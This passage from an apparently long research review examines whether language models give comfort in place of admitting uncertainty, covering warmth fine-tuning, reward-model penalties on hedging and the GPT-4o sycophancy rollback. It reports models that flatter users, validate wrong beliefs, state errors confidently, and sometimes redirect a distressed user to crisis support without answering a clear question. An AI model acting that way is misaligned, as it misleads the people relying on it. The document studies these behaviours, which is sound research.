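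Current models also differ in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports on eight models that answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and could decline to choose. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one increased abstention by only about five percentage points on average. Some abstentions may reflect real ignorance, but if a model abstains often whether or not the right answer is listed, its abstentions give the user little information. This is a problem for the signal account, which requires admissions of ignorance to depend on the question and not only on the model's general tendency to abstain.

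### Neurons that respond to ambiguity

A model may fail to mention that a question is ambiguous because it never detected the ambiguity, or because what it detected didn't affect its reply. To find out which, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, examined the activations of three small open models:

1. They gave each model ambiguous questions, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", and clear versions that added a detail such as "in Russia".
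2. At one layer of the model, they averaged the activations over all the words of the question to get a list of numbers, h.
3. They fitted a simple classifier, probability of ambiguity = σ(w · h + b), where the weights w show how much each number contributes and σ turns the total into a probability.
4. They added random noise to the numbers with the largest weights, to see which ones the classifier depended on.

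The classifiers were correct on roughly 91% to 97% of new questions. They depended mostly on one neuron (one number in the list) each in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and on three in Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons mattered in both datasets tested.

The researchers then changed only these neurons and retested the models on ambiguous AmbigQA questions that they had previously answered directly. Llama now abstained on 52% of the questions, Mistral on 18% and Gemma on 13%. Changing all the neurons at that layer raised the rates to between 54% and 69%.

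This suggests that a model can have information about ambiguity before it starts its reply and still answer as if the question were clear. But each clear question was an ambiguous one with details added, so the neurons might be responding to a place or a date instead. As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues ran classifiers that used only these neurons on 1,000 trivia questions, most of them clear. The classifiers correctly labeled 89% to 99% of them as clear. A stricter test would use short, clear questions and long, detailed ones that are still ambiguous.

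The change in behaviour is also less surprising than it sounds. To decide how to alter the neurons, the researchers compared ambiguous questions on which a model had abstained with clear ones it had answered, so the alteration pushed the model towards abstaining as well as towards treating the question as ambiguous. That also makes it unfair to count the result against the substitution account, even though the altered models asked for clarification or declined to answer. The researchers didn't score how warm the replies were.

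### Reading other people's minds

Questions about other people's feelings give models more opportunity to offer comfort. Yuan and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts about romance, teachers, workplaces and friendships, all based on situations the first author had encountered. The narrator was directly involved in half of them and described someone else's situation in the other half. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every prompt once, in March 2025.

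The researchers counted only 9 of the 72 replies as preserving the uncertainty. The other 63 used words such as "maybe" but still favoured one interpretation or gave advice that assumed one. In one case, a woman had laughed all evening and then left without mentioning another date. Gemini replied that there was "a strong possibility" that she wanted to meet again.

The figure of nine is probably too high by the study's own standard, which required a reply to avoid every form of closure. All 24 Gemini replies and 23 of the 24 from GPT-4o gave advice that assumed an interpretation, and 22 of Claude's 24 hedged while favouring one. That leaves at most three replies that could have met the standard.

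On the other hand, the standard may be too strict. When a user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini recommended a direct but gentle conversation. Yuan and colleagues counted this as closure because the advice treated the problem as an awkward moment that the friends could get past. But talking to the friend is also the obvious way to find out which explanation is right.

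The first author did the coding, in discussion with the team, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between coders. The researchers told all the models they were helping someone interpret an ambiguous situation, which encourages them to offer an interpretation. The study is good evidence that models give this kind of reply, but weak evidence of how often they do.

A model can settle on an interpretation without comforting the user. In 20 of the 72 replies, the model developed the user's own reading of events, which is welcome if the user is hopeful and upsetting if they are worried. In nine others, it replaced that reading with a different one. For example, when a student was afraid that a teacher didn't think much of them, Claude replied that the student was "probably reading too much into it". Claude had no evidence for this reassurance. The reply closely matches the substitution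 account, but it is a single case. Yuan and colleagues warn that the most comforting response may not be the most honest one, but they didn't measure comfort.

### Comfort where a question belongs

None of these studies measures the warmth of replies to clear and unclear versions of the same question. The closest evidence comes from research on emotional support, where a reply could naturally include both comfort and clarifying questions.

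Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, analysed replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Three models validated or reassured the user in 90% to 96% of their replies, but asked a question in only 1% to 11%. The models seem to have offered comfort instead of asking questions, but a long, detailed post may not call for a question, and the researchers didn't sort the posts by clarity.

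Models validate users so often that whether a reply contains any validation can't depend very much on how clear the post is, although the amount of validation still could. Suppose half the posts were unclear, and a model validated the user in 96% of all its replies. Even if it validated every user whose post was unclear, it must also have validated 92% of those whose posts were clear. With an overall rate of 90%, that 92% would fall to 80%. Such a small difference fits the view that models are warm to everyone who seems to need support, whether or not they understand the problem.

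Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, sent the same scripted messages to 17 therapists and seven chatbots. One script was about a conflict between a partner and family, and the other was about depression and social anxiety. The last two rows of the table adjust the averages for length, because the chatbots wrote far more than the therapists.

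| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests per 1,000 words | 16.8 | 2.4 |
| Reassurances per 1,000 words | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The chatbots reassured the user eight times as often as the therapists did, but only about twice as often per word. The therapists asked for detail twice as often as the chatbots, and seven times as often per word. Relative to length, then, the chatbots differed from the therapists more in how rarely they asked for detail than in how often they reassured. They also made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists, so advice replaced questions at least as much as reassurance did.

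The therapists noticed the lack of questions too. One objected to replies along the lines of "love conquers all" when nobody knew whether the couple had been together for a week or three years. The substitution account predicts this pattern, but the study had no version of the script that supplied the missing background, so the chatbots might have been just as reassuring with it. The chatbots also date from May 2024, and several were designed for companionship.

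Clarifying questions can have some of the same effects as warmth. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that answering them can make people feel better understood and more willing to accept a recommendation that still has unresolved problems. A model that asks the woman which fingers tingle may therefore gain her trust before it has a better answer.

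## Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

Researchers can also train a model to be warmer and measure whether it makes more mistakes. A loss of accuracy would show that developers can't easily change a model's tone without also changing its answers. It wouldn't show that uncertainty makes models warmer, because the experiment tests the opposite causal direction. Mistakes are also only a rough guide to how uncertain a model is.

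### Kinder replies, more mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They took 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. They sampled equally from six types, including requests for facts, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused.
2. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in the voice of the user's closest friend, with instructions to keep the facts the same. The researchers checked 50 of the results against the originals.
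3. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they used the versions saved after two passes.
4. They put 1,625 questions to the original and warm versions of each model, and GPT-4o marked the free-text answers.

The researchers measured warmth with the GPT-2 score, which is unreliable for comparing short replies with long ones, but human raters also judged the warm models' replies to be warmer.

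Training models to be warm raised their error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a question about whether coughing prevents heart attacks. Most models answer that the claim is a hoax, but a warm one might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

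*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports an average increase in errors of 7.43 percentage points, or about seven more wrong answers per hundred questions, from a regression that allowed for differences between models and tasks. Its abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost after warmth training, which helps to explain the difference.

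| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 14.7 |

Each of the five models received nine kinds of message, with and without a wrong belief, which makes 90 combinations. The nine kinds were plain questions, three moods, three ways of relating to the model and two levels of stakes. Accuracy fell by ten points or more in about a third of the combinations, nearly all of them from Mistral Small or Qwen, and the largest drop was 27.5 points. The abstract's range therefore seems to describe the worst third of the results. On plain questions, the warm GPT-4o gave about four more wrong answers per hundred than the original.

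In the regression, the gap was 11.9 points when users were sad, 60% larger than for plain questions. Sadness widened the gap for only three of the five models, and narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral Small. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model.

Adding sad sentences to the questions changed the original models' accuracy by at most 1.3 points. This is mild evidence against the version of the common-cause account in which a user's distress makes an ordinary model less reliable. It doesn't test the version in which distressed people write vaguer messages, because the researchers left the questions otherwise unchanged.

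Warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user stated a wrong belief, they made 11 points more errors than the original models.

### Was warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning changes more than tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the errors. One was length, because the warm replies averaged 734 characters and the original ones 877. Longer replies had slightly fewer errors, by 0.32 points per 100 characters, and adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth training from 7.43 points to 6.99. The adjustment may be a little too small, because warm replies use some of their characters for sympathy, which leaves fewer for the answer than their total length suggests.

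Fine-tuning might also have damaged the models in general. Four of the five scored about as well as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Llama 8B lost 8.6 points. But a steady MMLU score is only weak evidence against general damage. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports on three chat models fine-tuned on short factual questions and answers. Their scores on four tests that required written answers fell by an average of 35 points, while their MMLU scores stayed within three points of the original. The comparison isn't exact, because those MMLU scores came from the probabilities of the answer options, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' models had to write their choice. School mathematics problems are a better check because the model has to write out a solution, and no warm model lost more than three points on them.

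In the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors by training three of the models to be cold. They had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, then fine-tuned the models on them. Qwen and GPT-4o did about as well as before, and Llama 70B improved from 78% to 85% on plain questions, which suggests that fine-tuning itself was not the cause. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

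The comparison between warm and cold training is less reliable for GPT-4o than for Qwen and Llama, which had identical settings for both styles. Cold training was unstable for GPT-4o, so the researchers used a lower learning rate, which made each training step change the model less. This may be part of the reason the cold GPT-4o stayed accurate.

Finally, the researchers instructed the models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them. Qwen's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a wrong belief. Llama 70B, however, became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions. When the user stated no wrong belief, it was at least as accurate as without the instruction on all nine kinds of message. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the effects of prompting as similar to those of fine-tuning but smaller and less consistent. That overstates the similarity for Llama, which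 lost accuracy only when the user stated a wrong belief and was also angry, sad or facing high stakes.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues gave the same warm instructions to two other models, with equally mixed results. GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, although the test required an exact match and may have penalised chatty paraphrases. Llama 8B's medical reasoning score halved, but its school mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long instructions helped it organise its work.

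### Ordinary conversations did similar damage

A simpler control than the cold one is to fine-tune a model on the unchanged conversations. Shi and colleagues did this with a larger collection of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They fine-tuned three small models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites based on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions.

Both studies took their questions on trivia, misconceptions and medicine from the same sources. The table shows the average change on these three tests, in percentage points. Its last column comes from a second experiment.

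| Model | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Warm replies, task-aligned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −0.6 |

Fine-tuning on the original replies lowered accuracy as much as fine-tuning on the warm ones. Without the first column, a reader might have attributed a loss of about six points to warmth. That loss is close to the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

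Shi and colleagues blame distribution shift, a mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the tasks the model does afterwards. The shared conversations run over many turns and cover many subjects, whereas most of the tests ask a single factual or reasoning question. As a model adapts to the conversations, it gets worse at the tests.

To check this, the researchers assembled 4,803 questions that resembled the tests more closely and had GPT-4o answer them warmly. Training on these "task-aligned" replies lowered the models' scores by only 0.6 points on average. Some of the new questions came from the practice portion of the medical test, which may have hidden a small loss of accuracy from warmth on that test. There were no practice questions for trivia or misconceptions, and scores on those tests barely fell either.

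Other research suggests that fine-tuning can damage a model's factual knowledge without any change in warmth. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a small Qwen model was fine-tuned on 15,000 examples of instructions and suitable responses. Its accuracy on facts outside the training set fell 7.4 points from its peak. A method that limits how far a model's outputs drift during training reduced the fall to 1.7 points.

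### Why the two controls may disagree

If fine-tuning on ordinary conversations makes models worse, it is odd that fine-tuning on cold versions of similar conversations didn't. One possible reason is that different models wrote the replies. The original replies came from an older version of ChatGPT, so a newer model trained on them partly learns to imitate a weaker one. GPT-4o wrote the cold replies and may have improved them, even though it was told to change only the style.

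Cold training also affects accuracy. A direct, concise style suits factual questions, and it made Llama 70B 7.1 points more accurate on plain questions than the original model. Warm training made it 4.8 points less accurate, so most of the roughly 12-point gap between the cold and warm versions came from cold training. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

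The models and the amount of training differed too. Ibrahim and colleagues made cold versions of only their three largest models, while Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only small ones. Ibrahim and colleagues' models went through 3,234 conversations in training (two passes through 1,617). Shi and colleagues' models went through 15,870, nearly five times as many, at twice the learning rate used for Ibrahim and colleagues' open models. More training on mismatched data probably does more general damage, which could hide a smaller effect of warmth.

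The form of the tests may matter most. Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in their own words, while Shi and colleagues tested medicine and misconceptions with multiple-choice questions. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did well on a multiple-choice exam but still made more mistakes in conversation. A model might pick the right answer from a list but, in a friendly conversation, call a myth fascinating instead of correcting it. If so, Shi and colleagues' tests would miss much of the loss of accuracy from warmth training.

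A better control would have GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a neutral style. Researchers could then fine-tune large and small models on the original, neutral, warm and cold replies and test them all in free text. Until someone does this, the most plausible reading is that fine-tuning itself caused much of the loss in the small models and that warmth caused some of the loss in the larger ones. The 7.43-point figure probably overestimates the effect of warmth alone.

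Any harm from warmth training may also depend on the training method. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies harmful requests rather than factual errors. General warmth training made models more willing to comply with such requests, but another form of fine-tuning made them both warmer and safer. The proposed explanation is that a model's activations have one direction for warmth and another for compliance. If the two directions are close together, pushing the model towards warmth also pushes it towards compliance. In all four models tested, the directions were further apart after fine-tuning.

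### Warmth and the honesty score

Shi and colleagues' own data complicate their defence of warmth. They included MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it expresses elsewhere, and whether those beliefs are true. One item tells the model to write a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. Scores run from 0 (least honest) to 1 (most honest).

For the task-aligned data, the researchers compared uniform warmth with an "adaptive" tone. GPT-4o wrote the adaptive replies in a direct style for mathematics and logic, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one for emotional support.

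| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original conversations | Warm conversations | Task-aligned, warm | Task-aligned, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

With task-aligned data, uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores but hardly affected their factual accuracy. Distribution shift is a less convincing explanation here, because the researchers chose this data to reduce it. The adaptive tone scored higher than uniform warmth in every case, but Llama and DeepSeek still scored below their starting points.

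This is evidence against uniform warmth, but it has gaps. The task-aligned experiment had no version with an ordinary tone, the same control that Shi and colleagues had found missing from the earlier study, so the drop from the starting score could come from the new data rather than the tone. The comparison between warm and adaptive replies is fairer because the questions were the same. But GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers from scratch, and an answer meant to correct a user firmly probably differs in content as well as tone.

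The shared conversations, which did have an ordinary-tone control, give the opposite result. All three models scored higher after training on the warm rewrites than after training on the original replies. MASK scores also vary widely for no obvious reason. Qwen's doubled after training on the original conversations, while DeepSeek's fell by more than a third. The test has only 125 items, so Qwen's drop from 0.31 to 0.22 is a difference of about 11 items. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without training it, its score rose from 0.12 to 0.44.

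The adaptive models may have been more honest partly because they were less warm. Across six measures of empathy and three models, the uniformly warm version ranked first in 17 of 18 comparisons with the untrained and adaptive versions. Choosing when to be warm may help, but these results don't separate that effect from the effect of being less warm.

Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies and training favours the ones that score best. They mainly rewarded empathy. The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia and MASK scores each fell by about six points out of 100. They did only one run, on one model, and no comparison run that rewarded something else, so it is again unclear whether warmth caused the drops.

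### How the scoring treated "I don't know"

Neither study measured hedging or counted admissions of ignorance separately, so neither tests the substitution account's prediction that warm models will stop saying "I don't know".

Ibrahim and colleagues searched for refusals, which they defined to include claims of not knowing as well as refusals on safety grounds. They left refusals out of the error rates, except on conspiracy theories, where they counted a refusal as correct. The table gives the number of refusals before and after warmth training, out of 14,000 replies in each case.

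| Model | Medicine | Trivia | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 633 → 50 | 18 → 80 | 184 → 66 |
| Llama 8B | 708 → 56 | 45 → 61 | 129 → 50 |
| GPT-4o | 40 → 35 | 3 → 4 | 130 → 80 |
| Mistral Small | 60 → 91 | 14 → 147 | 94 → 261 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 → 64 | 7 → 93 | 266 → 124 |

After warmth training, the two Llama models almost stopped refusing medical questions. The cold version of Llama 70B refused 710 times, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the change. This seems to fit the substitution account, with the warm models answering where the originals had declined. On trivia, however, refusals became more common in all five models. Few trivia questions raise safety concerns, so these refusals may have been admissions of ignorance, in which case warmth training made the models slightly more candid.

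Both patterns could be partly artificial, because the search looked for fixed phrases. It included "I am unable" and "I do not have" but not "I'm unable" or "I don't have", so it could miss refusals by the warm models, which had learned to use contractions. It also included "I can't", so it could count expressions of sympathy such as "I can't imagine how hard this is" as refusals. It didn't include "I don't know".

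GPT-4o marked any reply that the search missed, and was told to mark it wrong only if it agreed with the incorrect answer or contradicted the correct one. "I don't know" does neither, nor does a comforting reply that doesn't answer the question, so GPT-4o may have marked both as correct. The extra errors were probably explicit false statements, so the study would have missed many of the evasive replies that the substitution account is about.

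Leaving out refusals can also make it look as if a model has lost knowledge when it has only started guessing. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 15 wrongly, and admits ignorance on the other five. If those five are left out, its error rate is 15 ÷ 95, or 15.8%. If the warm version guesses wrong on all five, its error rate is 20%, even though it has lost no knowledge. For the Llama models, the missing refusals could explain at most about four percentage points of the increase in medical errors, and much less on the other tasks.

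Shi and colleagues treated non-answers differently. Their trivia test required the right answer, so "I don't know" counted as a mistake. For MASK, the judge model put ambiguous, evasive and refusing replies in a single category, so a kind admission of ignorance would have been classified the same way as a vague attempt to placate the user.

One of their findings does suggest that models sometimes comfort the user instead of answering. When they added an emotional sentence after medical questions, the original Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 17%. In some cases, the model directed the user to crisis support and didn't answer the question. The questions were as clear as before, so the user's emotion was probably the trigger. This fits the common-cause account better than the idea that the model was hiding that it didn't know the answer.

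The published examples also don't settle how warm models express doubt. A warm Mistral Small suggested that Hitler had escaped to Argentina, but added that there was "no definitive proof". A warm GPT-4o told a user how special it was that they felt comfortable sharing, then stated without hedging that the Second World War was the deadliest war with no American involvement.

Researchers could test whether these errors are linked to uncertainty by sampling each original model's answers many times before training it to be warmer. Guo and colleagues found that models generally give up an answer more readily when they were initially unsure of it. If warmth training mainly introduces errors where answers already varied from sample to sample, it does the most harm on questions where the model should express the most doubt. If consistent answers become wrong just as often, the extra errors have little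 to do with the model's uncertainty.

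## Do human raters and reward models favour warmth over admitted ignorance?

The warm models in those experiments learned from rewritten conversations. Commercial assistants also learn from people's choices between replies, which could create a link between warmth and uncertainty. If raters mark down "I don't know" and reward sympathy, training may teach a model to express sympathy when it has no answer. There is good evidence that expressing doubt lowers a reply's score, but much less evidence that warmth raises it.

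### How choices become rewards

A reward model gives each reply a score, r. For two replies to the same message, A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between their scores into the probability that a rater picks A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, while a lead of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring reply 62% and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to this sum if the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

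Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, and the preference data don't include the rater's reasons for choosing a reply. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a rater may weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the reward model is trained only on which reply the rater chose. It may therefore learn a superficial pattern, such as rewarding polite replies whether or not they are good.

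### Why a general taste for warmth isn't enough

For illustration, suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a right verdict, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for no verdict, and takes off 0.5 for admitting ignorance. If a language model's confidence p matches its accuracy, a verdict earns it 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 points on average, so it scores best by giving a verdict when p is above 50%. Below that, the highest-scoring reply gives no verdict and doesn't admit ignorance. It needn't be warm, because these scores don't reward warmth.

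Now suppose that warmth adds 0.3 to the score of every reply. The model should always be warm, and the cut-off stays at 50%. Its replies are equally warm at every level of confidence, so a researcher would find no link between warmth and uncertainty.

The result changes if the value of warmth depends on the rest of the reply. Sympathy might get in the way of a clear answer but improve a reply that has none. Suppose its net value is −0.2 with a clear answer and 0.4 without one.

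| Confidence | Plain verdict | Warm verdict | Warm, no verdict | Warm admission of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 30% | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

When the model is more than 60% confident, a plain verdict scores highest. Below that, the highest-scoring reply is warm, gives no verdict and doesn't admit uncertainty. A model that is 70% sure the woman with the tingling hand has a compressed nerve scores best by telling her that she has one, while a model that is 50% sure scores best by telling her that it's going to be okay. The substitution account predicts this pattern, which arises even if no rater wants to be misled.

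The kind admission always scores 0.5 less than the comforting reply because admitting ignorance carries a 0.5 penalty. Removing the penalty would only make the two replies tie. If admitting ignorance instead added 0.1 to the score, the kind admission would score 0.5 and be the best reply whenever confidence was below 62.5%.

This example treats warmth as all or nothing. If a model can choose how much sympathy to offer, the link between uncertainty and warmth can arise even when warmth doesn't lower the rating of a reply that gives a verdict, as long as an extra sentence of sympathy raises the rating more in a reply that contains no answer. Either way, raters have to value tone more when a reply has less substance, so a general liking for warmth can't produce the link.

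### Raters dislike doubt a little, and reward models dislike it a lot

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated why an earlier generation of chat models was overconfident. They counted hedges and boosters in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and boosters in 2.95% and 2.72% respectively. The raters therefore showed no preference for certainty, but they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

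This bias is small, and some of it may be justified, because the paired answers differ in other ways and the one that hedges may also be worse.

The reward model trained on these data penalised hedging much more heavily than the raters did. In Zhou and colleagues' test with questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means that the plain reply should be preferred 99.7% of the time. The comparison with the raters isn't exact, because questions about capital cities rarely call for hedging, while the datasets cover all sorts of requests. Still, it suggests that a mild preference among people can become a severe penalty in training. Of three versions of GPT-3, the two from before training on human feedback used more hedges than boosters,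 and the one from after it used more boosters than hedges.

Newer reward models have the same fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and the leader of a standard ranking. They took questions on general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should rank the replies in this order:

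right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five got the last step backwards, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at recognising right answers also fell by an average of 22.6% when only the right answer was hedged.

These experiments don't quite measure the penalty for admitting ignorance, because a response like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Nouakchott" still gives an answer. A bare "I don't know" might score lower because it is less useful, or higher because it can't be wrong.

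The evidence on replies that decline to answer is mixed. Movva et al. report in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, tend to vote against refusals. Many of those votes favoured toxic replies, so the refusals were often about safety, not ignorance. Oprea and Bâra found signs of refusal in 72% to 73% of both chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 170,000 choices collected by Anthropic.

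People may mind doubt less when they would bear the consequences of a mistake. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) offered people two versions of ChatGPT's replies, one of which marked what was true and what was false. A clear majority chose the unmarked version, but participants split almost evenly when they had to take responsibility for their choice. Someone deciding whether to see a doctor has that responsibility, unlike a paid rater who will never act on the advice. Preference data may therefore underestimate how much users value candour.

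### Vague replies score better than they should

In the worked example, a reply without a verdict scores zero, which is better than a verdict that is likely to be wrong would score on average. Real reward models may score replies with little content even higher.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how much vagueness affects reward models' scores when little else changes. They had a language model rewrite an answer to make it vaguer, then rewrite the vague version to make it specific again. Because both texts had been rewritten, traces of rewriting couldn't easily explain a difference in score. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

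On vagueness, four reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, choosing the vague reply much more often than people did. Three commercial models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) were also far too lenient. This matters because developers increasingly use such models in place of human raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. The same could be true of "It's going to be okay", which is hard to disprove when it is said. But the vague replies in this test weren't evasive or comforting. Most of the questions were about language-processing research, and an example of the style is the statement that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". The study shows that a reply can lose content without losing many points, but it doesn't show that warmth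 compensates for the lost content.

### Little sign of a general taste for warmth

Oprea and Bâra measured how tone relates to people's choices in HH-RLHF. Being chosen had a correlation of about 0.017 with positive sentiment and about −0.007 with politeness markers. Sentiment therefore accounts for roughly 0.03% of the variation in choices (0.017 squared).

That probably understates the role of warmth. Sentiment is a poor measure of sympathy, since "That sounds really frightening" is warm but negative in wording. The responses the researchers analysed also averaged about 950 characters, and nearly three-quarters contained signs of refusal. Those figures are so high that the researchers probably scored whole conversations, including the part both versions share, which would shrink any correlation.

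In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The rejected reply is cheerful ("I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake") and asks how the user feels when sober. The chosen reply suggests that the user drinks to cope with stress and recommends deep breaths. Both replies are friendly, so simple measures of tone would miss that the chosen one is more useful.

Other studies also find that warmth has no broad advantage. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analyses ratings of replies from 21 models and finds that people like good reasoning and nuance more than compassion. Using their GPT-2 score for warmth, Cheng and colleagues found that the replies people preferred were on average less warm and 4% less human-like. This held within every topic they examined, including life advice.

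Reward models don't seem to favour warmth by default either. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 24 questions about values and rewrite each answer in 16 styles. Given no information about the user, six reward models and model judges tended to choose the colder, more formal version of the same answer. Most also chose the longer version, so they probably didn't choose colder answers for being shorter.

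In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to 256,000, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's highest-scoring answers included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder".

The reward models made finer distinctions among positive words than among negative ones. When Christian and colleagues asked a negative question instead, the pattern reversed. So the models were scoring words by how well they fit the question, and had no fixed preference for pleasant ones. Scores for single words are also weak evidence of how the models would score a paragraph of sympathy.

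Raters also differ in the tone they prefer. Movva et al. report that Reddit users like informality and jokes, whereas HH-RLHF raters dislike them. Training on one group's choices could produce a noticeably warmer model than training on another's.

There is stronger evidence that human raters favour agreement than that they favour warmth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as well as a large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%.

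The gap between human raters and model judges was larger for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote replies to agree effusively with the user. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while the three commercial judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges may therefore train a model that flatters more than people prefer.

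### What happened to GPT-4o

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows that users' approval can quickly change a model's manner. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

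The new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. Some expert testers had thought it seemed slightly off, but small-scale trials suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much attention to short-term feedback.

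This is a real case in which user feedback apparently made a model too supportive. But OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. It also published nothing on whether the extra support appeared mainly where the model was unsure. If the update made every reply more flattering, as in the version of the worked example where warmth adds 0.3 everywhere, there would be no link between warmth and confidence.

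### Does tone count for more when there is no answer?

The worked example assumes that warmth adds more to a response's score when the response gives no verdict than when it gives one. No known study has measured this directly, but two results are consistent with parts of it.

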